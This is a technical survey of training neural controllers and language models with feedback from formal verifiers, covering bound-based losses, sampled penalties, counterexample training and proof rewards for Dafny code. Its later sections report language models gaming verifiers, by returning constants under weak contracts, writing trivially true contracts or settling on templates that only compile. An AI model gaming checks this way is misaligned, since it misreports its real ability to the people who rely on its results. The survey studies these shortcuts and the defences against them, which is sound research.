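"Relaxed" verification means fast verification with bounds that may be loose. Chaudhury and colleagues want policies that such a verifier can check while the vehicle is operating. In one experiment, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to pass two obstacles. A simple linear policy reached the goal and avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but the verifier's boxes touched an obstacle, so the proof failed. A neural network with three hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes avoided both obstacles.

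They also trained two policies, one with a weight of 4 on the size of the boxes and the other with a weight of 0.05. The vehicle moved almost identically under both, but the bounds were much tighter with the larger weight.

Another term in the loss rewards boxes that stop moving. In one run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. Any state in the earlier box therefore leads to another state in that box, so a finite calculation proves that the vehicle never leaves it. However, the box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal region was 1 by 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside.

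The method also worked for a drone model with six state variables over 20 steps. On a small oscillator benchmark, training took 44.52 seconds, compared with 187.60 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the gradient numerically instead of computing it from the bounds. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that penalties do not guarantee a safe result, so the verifier still has to check whether the trained policy meets the requirement.

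### Larger systems and faster bounds

More recent work makes the bounds much faster to compute. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes DiffReach, a tool that computes the states a system can reach. It represents the state as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus a small interval for the remaining error. In the halving example above, this would keep the state and the correction linked, so x − 0.5x would become 0.5x instead of a wider interval. For continuous motion, DiffReach approximates the path over short periods with simple polynomials and encloses the approximation error in the interval. All its arrays have a fixed size, which suits graphics processors.

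On a network with random weights and a horizon of 10 steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than CROWN, and its bounds were only slightly looser. Shen and Chou also tested a swarm of six linked drones with 72 state variables over 100 steps, or two seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one drone.

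Shen and Chou train with an ordinary prediction or tracking loss plus a penalty on the total width of the bounds. Like Wu and colleagues, they lengthen the horizon gradually. They also start with a larger initial uncertainty than they need and reduce it, whereas CAROL starts with almost no distortion and increases it. Shen and Chou trained both controllers and models of the environment, for a single drone and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The trained networks had much tighter bounds and performed only slightly worse. The controllers learned from recordings of an existing controller, so these experiments do not show how the penalty would interact with a task reward.

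The swarm has six times as many state variables as Wu and colleagues' 3D drone and a horizon almost seven times as long. But the swarm test only measured the bounds, whereas Wu and colleagues proved that trained controllers avoid obstacles. Long horizons also remain difficult for trained controllers. When Shen and Chou extended their drone controller's horizon fivefold, the bounds became infinite in 42 per cent of trials. In the rest, the median volume of the bounds was 18.6 times that of the sampled states. Splitting the range of initial orientations into eight pieces reduced these figures to 24 per cent and 6.2 times.

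### Proofs that depend on a learned model

Training an environment model to have tight bounds also risks making it smoother than the real system, because smoother models give tighter bounds. Shen and Chou found that their bounds closely matched sampled runs of the true dynamics, but their formal guarantee covers only the learned model.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) address this in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* by adding a measured error margin to the model. They set the margin with conformal prediction, using the model's errors on data held back from training. For example, with 99 held-out errors and a target of 90 per cent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. A new error from the same source falls within it with probability at least 90 per cent.

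The simplest way to keep the total risk over a 50-step run below 10 per cent is to limit the risk at each step to 0.2 per cent, but this makes the margins very wide. Ma and colleagues instead calibrate a single weighted maximum of the errors over the run. During training, another neural network approximates the margins, so the safety loss remains differentiable. In seven test settings, their policies had stronger guarantees than those produced by the other methods they compared, and still earned high rewards. Unlike the proofs by Wu and colleagues, these guarantees do not require known dynamics, but they hold only with a stated probability.

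That probability also depends on which policy collected the data. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to runs of that policy, and that a different controller produces a different distribution of runs. Every training update changes the policy, so a margin measured early in training may be too small later. Engineers can recalibrate the margin with fresh data from the final policy, but a wider margin may invalidate a proof that succeeded during training.

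## When verification is too slow to run at every step

The training methods described so far rely on bounds that take a fraction of a second to compute. More precise checks, especially those that follow a policy over many steps, usually take much longer. In 2023, two leading tools each took more than 100 seconds to check a small two-layer controller for an oscillator with two state variables. At that speed, running the check at each of 100,000 training steps would take almost four months.

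The time can also depend heavily on the network's size. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated car that must climb a hill. One check with the tool Verisig 2.0 took 45.5 seconds when the two hidden layers had 16 units each, and 3,709 seconds when they had 200. More recent figures for small networks can be lower. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), Clement, Pierro and colleagues ran an exact verifier on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the final check took between about 3 and 77 seconds on average, depending on the task. Even 3 seconds per step would add about three and a half days to a run of 100,000 steps.

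Researchers have therefore tried to get useful feedback from faster or less frequent checks. They estimate the verifier's result by sampling, run the verifier only between rounds of training, train on the counterexamples it finds, or verify a simpler program in place of the network.

### Estimating how often a policy breaks a rule

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map. The policy receives 11 laser distance readings and the target's distance and direction, and picks one of a few movements. One property is that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. This property's input set X contains every input with a middle laser reading of at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the other values.

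A tool called ProVe can calculate the exact share of X in which the policy picks the forbidden movement, but it took about 157 seconds on average. Marchesini and colleagues instead estimate this share by running the policy on random inputs from X and counting the forbidden choices. They subtract this estimate from the reward when the robot is in the input set of one or more properties.

With 10,000 samples, the estimate took 0.06 seconds, while the exact calculation took about 2,600 times as long. Averaged over ten partly trained policies and three properties, the estimates were also close to the exact share of 76.5 per cent, at 76.0 per cent with 100 samples and 76.2 per cent with 10,000.

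However, sampling can easily estimate a share of about three quarters. It works much less well near the end of training, when violations should be rare. Like ordinary testing, it can easily miss them all, and the penalty is then zero although counterexamples remain. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ran the exact tool on their finished policies.

Unlike a score based on bounds, sampling measures what the policy does, so loose bounds cannot lower the score of a policy that behaves correctly. However, training no longer favours networks that are easy to verify, which may make the final check slower. Like the verifier reward in *C3*, the estimate also does not directly identify which action the learner should change.

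The researchers tested the trained policies in an unfamiliar environment with fixed and moving obstacles. Driving through an obstacle incurred a penalty but didn't stop the robot, so a policy could reach more targets by ignoring obstacles.

| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Fixed penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Adaptive multiplier on collisions | 2.5 | 18.2 |
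| Sampled penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |

The sampled penalty gave the lowest collision cost and, compared with the task reward alone, lost the fewest targets. Part of the benefit may come from the hand-written rules, which contain knowledge about obstacles that the other methods had to learn from collisions. The exact check of the finished policies showed a smaller advantage. For policies trained with fixed obstacles, the violation measure summed over the three properties was 1.11 with the sampled penalty and 1.21 with the collision penalty, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

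Hand-written properties also missed some unsafe states, because on average fewer than one property covered each unsafe state the robot encountered. After each unsafe step, Marchesini and colleagues therefore added a property that forbids the same action in a small box around that state. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) build all their properties this way and merge similar pairs into the smallest box that contains both. Their policies had higher returns and fewer violations than policies trained with hand-written properties. But a merged box can include states in which nothing went wrong, so the penalty may discourage an action where it is safe. For example, two equal squares that touch at a corner merge into a square with twice their combined area.

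### Verifying between rounds of training

A check that takes a minute is practical if it runs a few dozen times instead of 100,000. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, a system that works this way. (This is not the Yang who wrote *C3* and CAROL.) Reintrainer trains the policy for several epochs, runs the verifier, adjusts the penalties for the next round, and repeats until the verifier has proved every property and training has converged.

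After a failed check, Reintrainer looks for the strictest version of the property that already holds. Suppose the output must be above 0 for every positive input. If the verifier disproves this but proves that the output is always above −10, the strictest limit that holds lies between −10 and 0. Reintrainer finds it by bisection, testing −5 first, then −2.5 if that holds or −7.5 if it fails. Locating the limit to within 0.1 takes about seven tests. Counterexamples can shorten the search. If the test at −5 fails on an input with an output of −6.2, Reintrainer can rule out every limit from −6.2 up.

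In Yang and colleagues' example, the limit is −5 at first and −2 after more training, so its gap from the required limit shrinks from 5 to 2. With an exact verifier, this gap is the size of the signed margin described earlier, measured on the policy's true outputs instead of on loose bounds.

The gap then scales the penalty for each step at which the policy breaks the rule. In the experiment that tested this feature, the scaling factor was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for no gap. The penalty therefore shrinks as the policy approaches a proof, but never by more than half. The effect also depends on the gap's units. If the gap can only range from 0 to 1, the factor stays between 0.5 and 0.73.

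The penalty is also larger deep inside X than near its edge. For the hill-climbing car, one property forbids accelerating to the left when the car is near the bottom of the valley (position between −0.6 and −0.4) and moving quickly to the right. If we consider only position and treat both edges equally, a violation at −0.5 is penalized ten times as heavily as one at −0.41, because the car at −0.41 is almost outside X. The smaller penalty may leave some violations near the edge uncorrected, although a proof has to cover those states too.

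Unlike the score in *C3*, the penalty applies to the action the policy took, so it identifies the action to avoid. If the policy rarely breaks the rule during training but the verifier still disproves the property, Reintrainer adds counterexamples to the replay buffer.

Yang and colleagues compared Reintrainer with plain training and with Trainify, the method that Jin and colleagues developed. They used six standard control tasks, one of them with two sizes of network:

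| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Plain training | Training time, Reintrainer and plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | proved | disproved | disproved | 878 s and 197 s |
| Cartpole | proved | disproved | disproved | 192 s and 60 s |
| Pendulum | proved | proved | proved | 809 s and 150 s |
| B1 | proved | proved | proved | 84 s and 80 s |
| B2 | proved | proved | proved | 140 s and 54 s |
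| Tora, smaller network | proved | disproved | disproved | 491 s and 33 s |
| Tora, larger network | proved | disproved | disproved | 751 s and 48 s |

Reintrainer changed the proof results on only three of the six tasks, because plain training already satisfied the other properties. Its average rewards were equal to or slightly better than those of plain training, and the slowest run took less than 15 minutes. During training, though, it broke the rules more often than plain training did on four of the tasks, with 400 violations compared with 68 on Pendulum. The method aims for a safe final policy, so it is less suitable when training itself must be safe.

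The Pendulum task also served to test each part of the penalty, with 20 training runs per version. Plain training earned an average reward of −146.5, a constant penalty −153.7, and the full method with the gap −144.8. The standard deviations were between 7 and 11, so all the differences are within about one standard deviation. The advantage of 1.7 over plain training could easily be chance. The advantage of 8.9 over a constant penalty is less likely to be, since averages over 20 runs vary much less than single runs. But the test compared only rewards, on a task where plain training already satisfied the property, so it does not show that the gap makes a proof more likely.

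Yang and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that their penalties leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their argument treats the penalty as potential-based shaping, which depends only on the state, but their penalty depends on whether the chosen action broke the rule. The argument also drops a term because it is usually small. When a property concerns a single decision, no later reward cancels the penalty. For example, if a forbidden action earns 1 and a permitted one earns 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 on the forbidden action makes the permitted one optimal.

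### Training on counterexamples

A failed check often produces a counterexample, which training can use directly. Trainify does this by changing how finely the policy distinguishes between states. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in that box. The method then repeats these steps:

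1. The policy trains on the boxes with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. For each box that the system can reach, the verifier looks up the action and uses the equations of motion to bound the states that can come next. It records every box that these bounds overlap.
3. The boxes and the possible moves between them form a finite graph. A model checker, a program that searches such graphs, tests whether every path satisfies the property.
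4. If the property fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it failed and resumes training.

In the hill-climbing task, a box might cover positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. If the action pushes the car to the right with a force of 0.001, the speed changes by 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p) at position p. One step later, the position is between 0 and 0.22 and the speed is between −0.0015 and 0.019. These ranges extend into neighbouring boxes, so the graph needs links to all of them.

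The verifier needs only one action per box, so the size of the network has little effect on verification time. When Jin and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 16 to 200 units, the time to prove that the car always reaches the top rose only from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds. The number of boxes has a much larger effect. A check took just over a second on Pendulum but 3,266 seconds on Cartpole, which has four state variables. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes for four variables, but ten trillion for the 13 inputs of the wheeled robot. Trainify also assumes that the equations of motion are known and deterministic.

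A counterexample may be false, because the bounds can include states that the real system never reaches. Jin and colleagues split the box anyway, which can add rounds of training but makes later checks more precise.

Splitting a box allows the policy to act differently in its two halves, but it does not change the reward, so if breaking the rule earns more task reward, training still favors breaking it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why Trainify failed on some of their properties. In their own tests, Jin and colleagues proved every property they chose, including one for Tora. The two results do not contradict each other, because the Tora property covered a limited number of steps, whereas Yang and colleagues required the system to stay safe at all times.

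Training can also use a verifier's counterexamples to correct the policy when it fails. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the verifier as the expert in imitation learning. On two grid puzzles, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, the method reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70 per cent. Each correction requires a better action as well as a counterexample, and a better action is easier to find in a small grid than in a task with continuous states and actions.

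The choice of counterexamples affects how quickly training succeeds. After a correction at a single point, the network may still fail at neighbouring points, in which case the next slow check will only return one of them. Clement and colleagues therefore look for whole regions of failure. They train a network that labels states as safe for a fixed controller. Every state labelled safe must satisfy the safety limits, and the controller must always move the system from it to another state labelled safe. A group of randomised decision trees finds boxes of states where these conditions often fail. The method then samples states from the boxes, keeps the actual counterexamples, and trains on them. The exact verifier runs only after this search has repeatedly found no counterexamples.

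On Pendulum, the method needed an average of 1,563 training iterations to obtain a proof, compared with 1,934 when counterexamples were drawn at random from the whole state space. This evidence is weak, because there were only three runs of each method and the standard deviation for random sampling was 506. The result was clearer for a robot arm with six state variables, where the method obtained a proof after 2,129 iterations on average and random sampling found none within 5,000.

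Clement and colleagues also compared their method with a gradient search, which follows the slope of the network towards a violation. On the robot arm, the total time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds, and the proof covered 70 per cent of the truly safe states, up from 49 per cent. On Cartpole, the time fell from 8,326 to 1,970 seconds, but coverage stayed at about 45 per cent because boxes fit the curved edges of the failing regions poorly. Across the five tasks, the exact verifier ran between one and seven times per training run on average. These experiments trained safety labels and left the controller unchanged. A policy in training also changes which states come next, so regions of failure may go out of date sooner.

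### Verifying a simpler program

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, 2020) considered it infeasible to verify a neural network repeatedly during training. Their system, REVEL, pairs the network with a simple program and verifies only the program. The program divides the state space into regions with straight boundaries and uses a linear formula to choose the action in each region.

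The verifier looks for a set of states φ that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system can never leave while the program is in control. At each step, REVEL takes the network's action if every possible next state lies in φ, and the program's action otherwise. The combined policy is therefore safe whatever action the network outputs.

Suppose a position x must stay between −1 and 1, an action a moves it to x + a, and a disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.1. The program always chooses a = −0.5x. From any x between −1 and 1, the next position lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so φ can be the whole permitted range. At x = 0.7, REVEL accepts an action of 0.1 from the network because the next position will lie between 0.7 and 0.9. An action of 0.3 could lead to 1.1, so REVEL uses the program's action of −0.35 instead.

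A program that never changed would limit what the network could try, so REVEL updates the program as well. Each round has three steps:

1. REVEL trains the network to copy the current program.
2. The network improves through ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program and φ stay fixed and keep every action safe.
3. REVEL searches for a new program that imitates the improved policy. It splits a region in two, fits a linear formula to each part, and considers only formulas that the verifier can prove safe.

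To reduce the computation needed for the third step, the verifier proves a range of coefficients safe at once. The search can then adjust the formula's coefficients within that range without another proof.

The network learns less when the program often replaces its actions, because the results then say nothing about the network's choices. Anderson and colleagues prove that, averaged over T rounds, the extra cost of REVEL's programs compared with the best possible program is at most of the order

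σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ.

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in fitting the new program, β the sampling bias, L how abruptly the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ the largest probability that the program takes over. More rounds reduce only the 1/T term, so frequent takeovers can cause a loss that remains however long training runs. The proof also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true of neural networks.

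In experiments on ten control tasks, REVEL kept training safe in many cases where an established safe-learning algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, did not. It also found better policies than methods with a fixed program. However, it needs a formula for the environment's worst-case behavior and an initial program with a proof, which engineers have to construct by hand.

Engineers can also use a program instead of a neural network as the final controller. If the verifier cannot supply a gradient, training can try a small change to the program's parameters in a random direction and the same change in the opposite direction, verify both versions, and move towards the one with the smaller worst-case violation. Each update needs at least two checks, which is practical for a program with a few linear formulas but often too slow for a neural network. However, a short program may not be able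 to represent the best policy.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how much verification they need, which properties they can handle, and what they require engineers to know about the environment.

| Method | Verification during training | Properties | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled penalty | none | single decisions | not needed |
| Rounds with a gap (Reintrainer) | several checks per property in each round | single decisions or several steps | needed only for several steps |
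| Refined boxes (Trainify) | a check of each property in each round | behaviour over many steps | exact equations without chance |
| Verified program (REVEL) | many quick checks of the program | never entering unsafe states | worst-case limits on each step |

A sensible first step is to time one check on a partly trained network. If it takes milliseconds, engineers can use the verifier at every update, as a reward or a loss. If it takes seconds or minutes, training in rounds is usually practical. For example, 30 rounds with two properties, nine checks per property and 20 seconds per check would add three hours. If a check takes hours, engineers can guide training with a sampled penalty and run the verifier at the end. They can also sample during each round and call the verifier only when sampling no longer finds violations.

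For a property that covers many steps, the model of the environment matters more than the verifier's speed. Trainify suits systems with few state variables and known equations, especially if the property requires something to happen eventually. REVEL is better when the policy learns on real equipment and a single unsafe action could cause damage, because the other methods allow violations during training. Without a model, engineers can still train on properties of single decisions, but they cannot prove how the whole system will behave over time.

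## Checking single actions or outputs instead of the whole policy

Most of the checks described so far concern the policy itself, and whether it behaves acceptably on every input in X. Researchers also use the term "verifier reward" for a much narrower check, in which the verifier examines one action or one piece of text that the network has just produced. If f is the policy and x₀ is the input it received, the two claims are

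- about the policy: for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y;
- about one output: f(x₀) lies in Y.

Checking a single output takes less computation than verifying the whole policy because the verifier does not need the network's weights. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the output is, so the method works for a language model with billions of weights, where interval bounds would be far too loose to use.

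Checking single actions or outputs also avoids some problems with scores based on bounds. The score depends on the input and output but not directly on the weights, so a standard learning algorithm does not omit part of the gradient. A stored score stays correct after the policy changes, and a policy cannot raise its score by becoming easier to bound.

However, a pass applies only to the output checked. If a policy passes 1,000 checks on randomly drawn inputs, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such inputs. Failures on rare inputs are therefore as easy to miss as in ordinary testing.

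The distinction between verifying an output and verifying the policy is easy to miss when the output is a computer program. A verifier can prove that a program written by a language model is correct for every input, but the proof doesn't cover the model, which is the policy. The model's inputs are prompts, and its answer to the next one may be wrong. This may not matter if engineers verify every program before using it, since they can discard those that fail. A controller, however, has to act at every step, so it needs a safe alternative whenever its chosen action fails the check.

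### Turning a proved model into a reward

For controllers, the check can come from a proof about a simplified model of the system. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model that combines a controller's choices with equations of motion. The model allows any action within certain limits, and a theorem prover shows that every run within those limits is safe. The tool ModelPlex then derives a monitor, a formula that is true if the model permits the chosen action. The monitor contains only arithmetic, comparisons and the words "and", "or" and "not", so evaluating it during training takes very little computation.

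Qian and Mitsch turn this formula into a number. A condition such as θ ≥ 0 becomes the value of θ, "and" becomes the smaller of two values, and "or" becomes the larger. If two quantities must be equal but are not, the score is minus the difference between them. The score is positive if the model permits the action and negative if it does not.

In their experiment, a simulated car has to obey changing speed limits. Before a lower limit, the monitor requires full braking once the remaining distance is no more than

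S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε),

where v is the car's speed, d is the next limit, A and B are the strongest acceleration and braking, and ε is the time between decisions. The first term is the distance needed to slow down, and the second allows for one more interval of full acceleration. With the experiment's values of 3 m/s² for A and B and 0.1 seconds for ε, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a limit of 40 km/h must brake from about 50 metres away.

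If only 40 metres remain, accelerating at 1 m/s² scores −4, braking at 2 m/s² scores −1, and full braking scores about 10. The score in *C3* was the same for every action at a given step, but this one differs between actions, so the learner can tell which is better. It also penalises the mistake before the car breaks the limit.

The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which compares quantities in different units. The −4 and −1 are differences in acceleration, while the 10 is a distance in metres, so one part can dominate merely because of its units. Qian and Mitsch let engineers rescale each part without changing its sign. They also add the score to the reward only when the monitor rejects an action, because otherwise the car could earn extra reward by driving needlessly far below the limit.

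Agents trained with this penalty generally kept further below the speed limit than an agent with an ordinary speeding penalty. Some still broke the limit when the next limit was lower, even though the model behind the reward was proved safe. The proof covers controllers that always choose a permitted action, but the reward penalizes other actions without preventing them.

Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* therefore uses the monitor twice. During training, the monitor supplies part of the reward. Afterwards, a separate network verifier checks the same formula as a property over whole regions of states, and only this second check can prove something about the policy.

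### Rewarding accurate predictions

A reward can also encourage a policy to predict the result of a check that will be unavailable after training. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, simulate 20 mobile users who run computing tasks themselves or send them to one of six satellites or four drones. Each user's policy has only local measurements. It predicts five quantities, such as how much time will remain before the deadline, and then chooses an action. The simulator computes the exact values for that action, and the reward is

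task reward − λᵥ × (total prediction error) − λ_c × (conflict between the action and the predictions).

The prediction term does not directly reward feasible actions, because it penalises a policy that correctly predicts a missed deadline no more than one that correctly predicts success. The task reward has to favour actions that succeed, and the last term discourages actions that the policy's own predictions rule out.

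With the same task reward, VERA completed 56.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 47.3 per cent for the strongest alternative. It violated the coverage requirement, that the chosen satellite or drone must be within reach, in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 52.7 per cent.

Most of the gain in completed tasks came from another part of the method, which compares candidate actions. For each decision, VERA samples eight candidates, scores them in the simulator while holding the other users' requests fixed, and favours the chosen action if it scores above average. Without this comparison, success fell from 54.6 to 40.1 per cent. Removing, shuffling or randomising the exact values changed success by at most 1.7 points. The exact values did more to prevent coverage violations, which fell to 2.4 per cent from 25.6 per cent in a version whose five internal numbers were not trained on them.

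The comparison failed in a separate test where users shared a limited resource. Every version that used it exceeded the shared capacity on 100 per cent of decisions, while versions without it did so on 1.4 to 5.7 per cent. Yin and colleagues explain that each candidate's score left out the harm to other users, so excessive requests always scored higher. Scoring actions one at a time works only if each score includes the action's effect on any shared limit.

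### Training a language model on program proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer gives each piece of code a contract that specifies which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every allowed input. Loops usually also need invariants, which are facts that stay true each time the loop repeats.

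Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs. The tasks were ordinary programming exercises that had been translated into Dafny contracts, 618 for training and 265 for validation. For each prompt, the model wrote eight programs, and each one earned

- 1 if it compiled, passed verification and passed a check for tampering,
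- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the tampering check but failed verification,
- 0 otherwise.

The tampering check compared the contract with the original and rejected certain commands that switch off verification. Training then made programs with above-average rewards more likely. It used about 200,000 verifier calls.

| Point in training | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.022 |
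| Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Validation reward fell after step 430 while training reward kept rising, which suggests overfitting to the training tasks. Because programs that compile but fail verification earn partial credit, the average reward can be higher than the share of programs that passed. A final reward of 0.539 means that between 49 and 54 per cent passed, depending on how many of the others compiled. The starting reward of 0.022 could mean that 22 per cent compiled and none passed.

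### What the high-scoring programs did

Tan then read the programs the model wrote for five validation tasks at successive stages of training. Those that passed were often only a few lines long, and the model's answers soon settled into repeated templates.

Some contracts were so weak that a program could satisfy them by returning the same constant for every input. Others included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the program only had to call it. The verifier's proofs were correct in both cases, but high scores did not show that the model could solve the intended problems.

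Returning a constant is the more serious case, because the program is wrong for the intended task. A program that calls a correct helper function still gives the right answer, and a programmer might well write it the same way. Its main effect is to make the model look more skilled than it is.

The automatic tampering check caught neither, because the programs left the contracts unchanged and used no forbidden commands. Tan found the problem by reading the outputs, and measurements of their length and similarity supported this finding. Five tasks out of 265 are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from such shortcuts.

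To find better tasks, Tan had another language model rate each one for difficulty, how faithfully its contract matched the written description, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Only 196 of the 677 exercises from the original source passed this filter, though it also removed tasks for being too easy. When Tan then trained on a broader set of filtered tasks, validation reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247 but ended at 0.097. Tan reports the final figure as a 9.7 per cent pass rate, but a model would earn the same reward if 97 per cent of its programs compiled and none passed verification.

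### How partial credit redirects training

Tan also found that the model drifted towards templates that compiled but did not pass verification. The training method makes this more likely than a reward of 0.1 might suggest. It compares the eight programs for a prompt by computing

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four of the eight programs compile, four do not, and none passes verification. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the programs that compile get an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If those four had passed verification and earned 1 each, their advantages would be the same. The small reward for compiling therefore has as much effect as the reward for verification would, whenever no program in the group passes. But if one program passes, three only compile and four do not compile, the three that only compile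 get an advantage of about −0.2.

A later experiment with a larger model showed a similar pattern. The model had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5 to 67 per cent, but the share that passed verification reached only about 10 per cent. Counting all four attempts, the model solved 31.1 per cent of the validation tasks, up from 5.4 per cent before training. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the model had learned to write better first attempts but rarely repaired a failed one.

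Partial credit can still help if it measures progress towards a proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the obligations, or separate statements that a proof must establish, before the model starts writing. The partial score is a weighted average of the share of obligations that the verifier can prove in each category. For example, suppose a task has two requirements on its result (category weight 1) and four array accesses that must stay within bounds (category weight 0.5). If the verifier proves one requirement and all four bounds, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.67.

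The count is fixed in advance, so the model cannot raise its score by adding easy obligations. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. A program with an altered contract loses 1 point, and one that relies on an unproved assumption loses at least 3. Neither gets the bonus, so both score below an honest partial attempt.

On one set of Dafny tasks, a model trained this way wrote verified programs for 93.5 per cent of the test tasks, up from 66.1 per cent before training. The same model reached 71.0 per cent when trained with a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. Running the verifier added little to training time because most calls overlapped with text generation.

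These safeguards protect the contract from changes but do not check whether it was adequate from the start. A program that returns a constant under a weak contract would still receive the full score. Ma and colleagues also tested their method on bugs in real Python projects. The model had to repair the project and separately write a small verified program that captured the required behaviour. The proof covered only the small program, not the repair. After training, 88.1 per cent of the small programs passed verification, but only 72.5 per cent of the repairs passed the project's own hidden tests.

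### Does the check cause the shortcuts?

Tan's inspection shows what the model produced but not why. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a different task, in which a model must find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A simple check accepts any answer that labels the given trains correctly, even one that only lists their names. A stricter check renames the trains, so a general rule still works but a list of names fails.

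Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the check that supplied the reward. With the simple check, a gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept growing, while with the stricter check it stayed near zero. The incomplete check was therefore enough to produce the shortcuts, at least on this kind of puzzle.

A model has even more freedom when it writes the contract itself. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that earned its verification reward by writing contracts so weak that they were trivially true. To counter this, the researchers added a reward based on the logical relation between contracts.

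### Translating requirements into logic

Sometimes the verifier can only check whether an output makes sense, because it has no formal statement of what the output should mean. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate written requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for how events may follow one another. For example, "whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, it must eventually recalibrate" becomes G(q → F s), where G means "always", F means "eventually", q is the detection and s is the recalibration.

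The reward has one part for valid grammar and another for a formula that some sequences of events satisfy and others violate, so contradictions and formulas that are always true don't earn the second part. The reward also subtracts a penalty if an automatic repair step had to correct the output. It doesn't compare the formula with the original sentence, so the formula above would earn full marks as a translation of any requirement.

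After training, 86.2 per cent of the outputs passed these checks, but only 27.8 per cent had the same meaning as the reference translation, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. In a sample of these errors, the most common mistake was applying an operator to the wrong part of the sentence, which changes the meaning but still produces a sensible formula.

The reward still seems to have helped. Without the reinforcement-learning stage, only 18.2 per cent of the translations were correct and about 73 per cent passed the checks. With it, the correct share of the passing formulas rose from about 25 to 32 per cent, which would not have happened if the model had merely learned to produce safe but irrelevant formulas. One likely reason is that the model had already learned from about 180,000 example translations, so its answers were at least related to the requirement from the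 start. However, the comparison removes the whole reinforcement-learning stage, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the verifier and how much from additional training.

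## Checking the network after training

A policy that learned from verifier feedback still needs a separate check, on frozen weights, before anyone relies on it. This post-training verification differs from feedback during training in several ways:

| | Feedback during training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|
| Network | changes with every update | frozen |
| Result | a score, a loss or examples to learn from | a proof, a counterexample or "unknown" |
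| Time for one check | usually milliseconds to minutes | up to hours or days |
| Inputs covered | often only those near visited states | all of X |
| Effect on the weights | changes them | none |

### Why a high training score is not a proof

Even a small update can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a policy's output must not exceed zero, and the verifier computes an upper bound of −0.001. If the next update adds 0.002 to the output layer's bias, the bound rises to 0.001 and the proof fails. Training normally updates the policy after computing each score, so even the last score is for the policy before its final update.

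The score may also hide failures, because in *C3* it covered only visited states and the learner could accept a lower score in exchange for more task reward. An average of 0.98 could come from a small shortfall in every state or a complete failure in one state out of fifty.

A low score is not a reason to discard a policy either, because a more precise check may still prove it correct.

Several of the studies described earlier therefore ran a separate check after training. The check for *C3* used 50 pieces instead of 5, and the one for CAROL used much smaller distortions. Some policies trained with Trainify failed the final check.

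### A procedure for the final check

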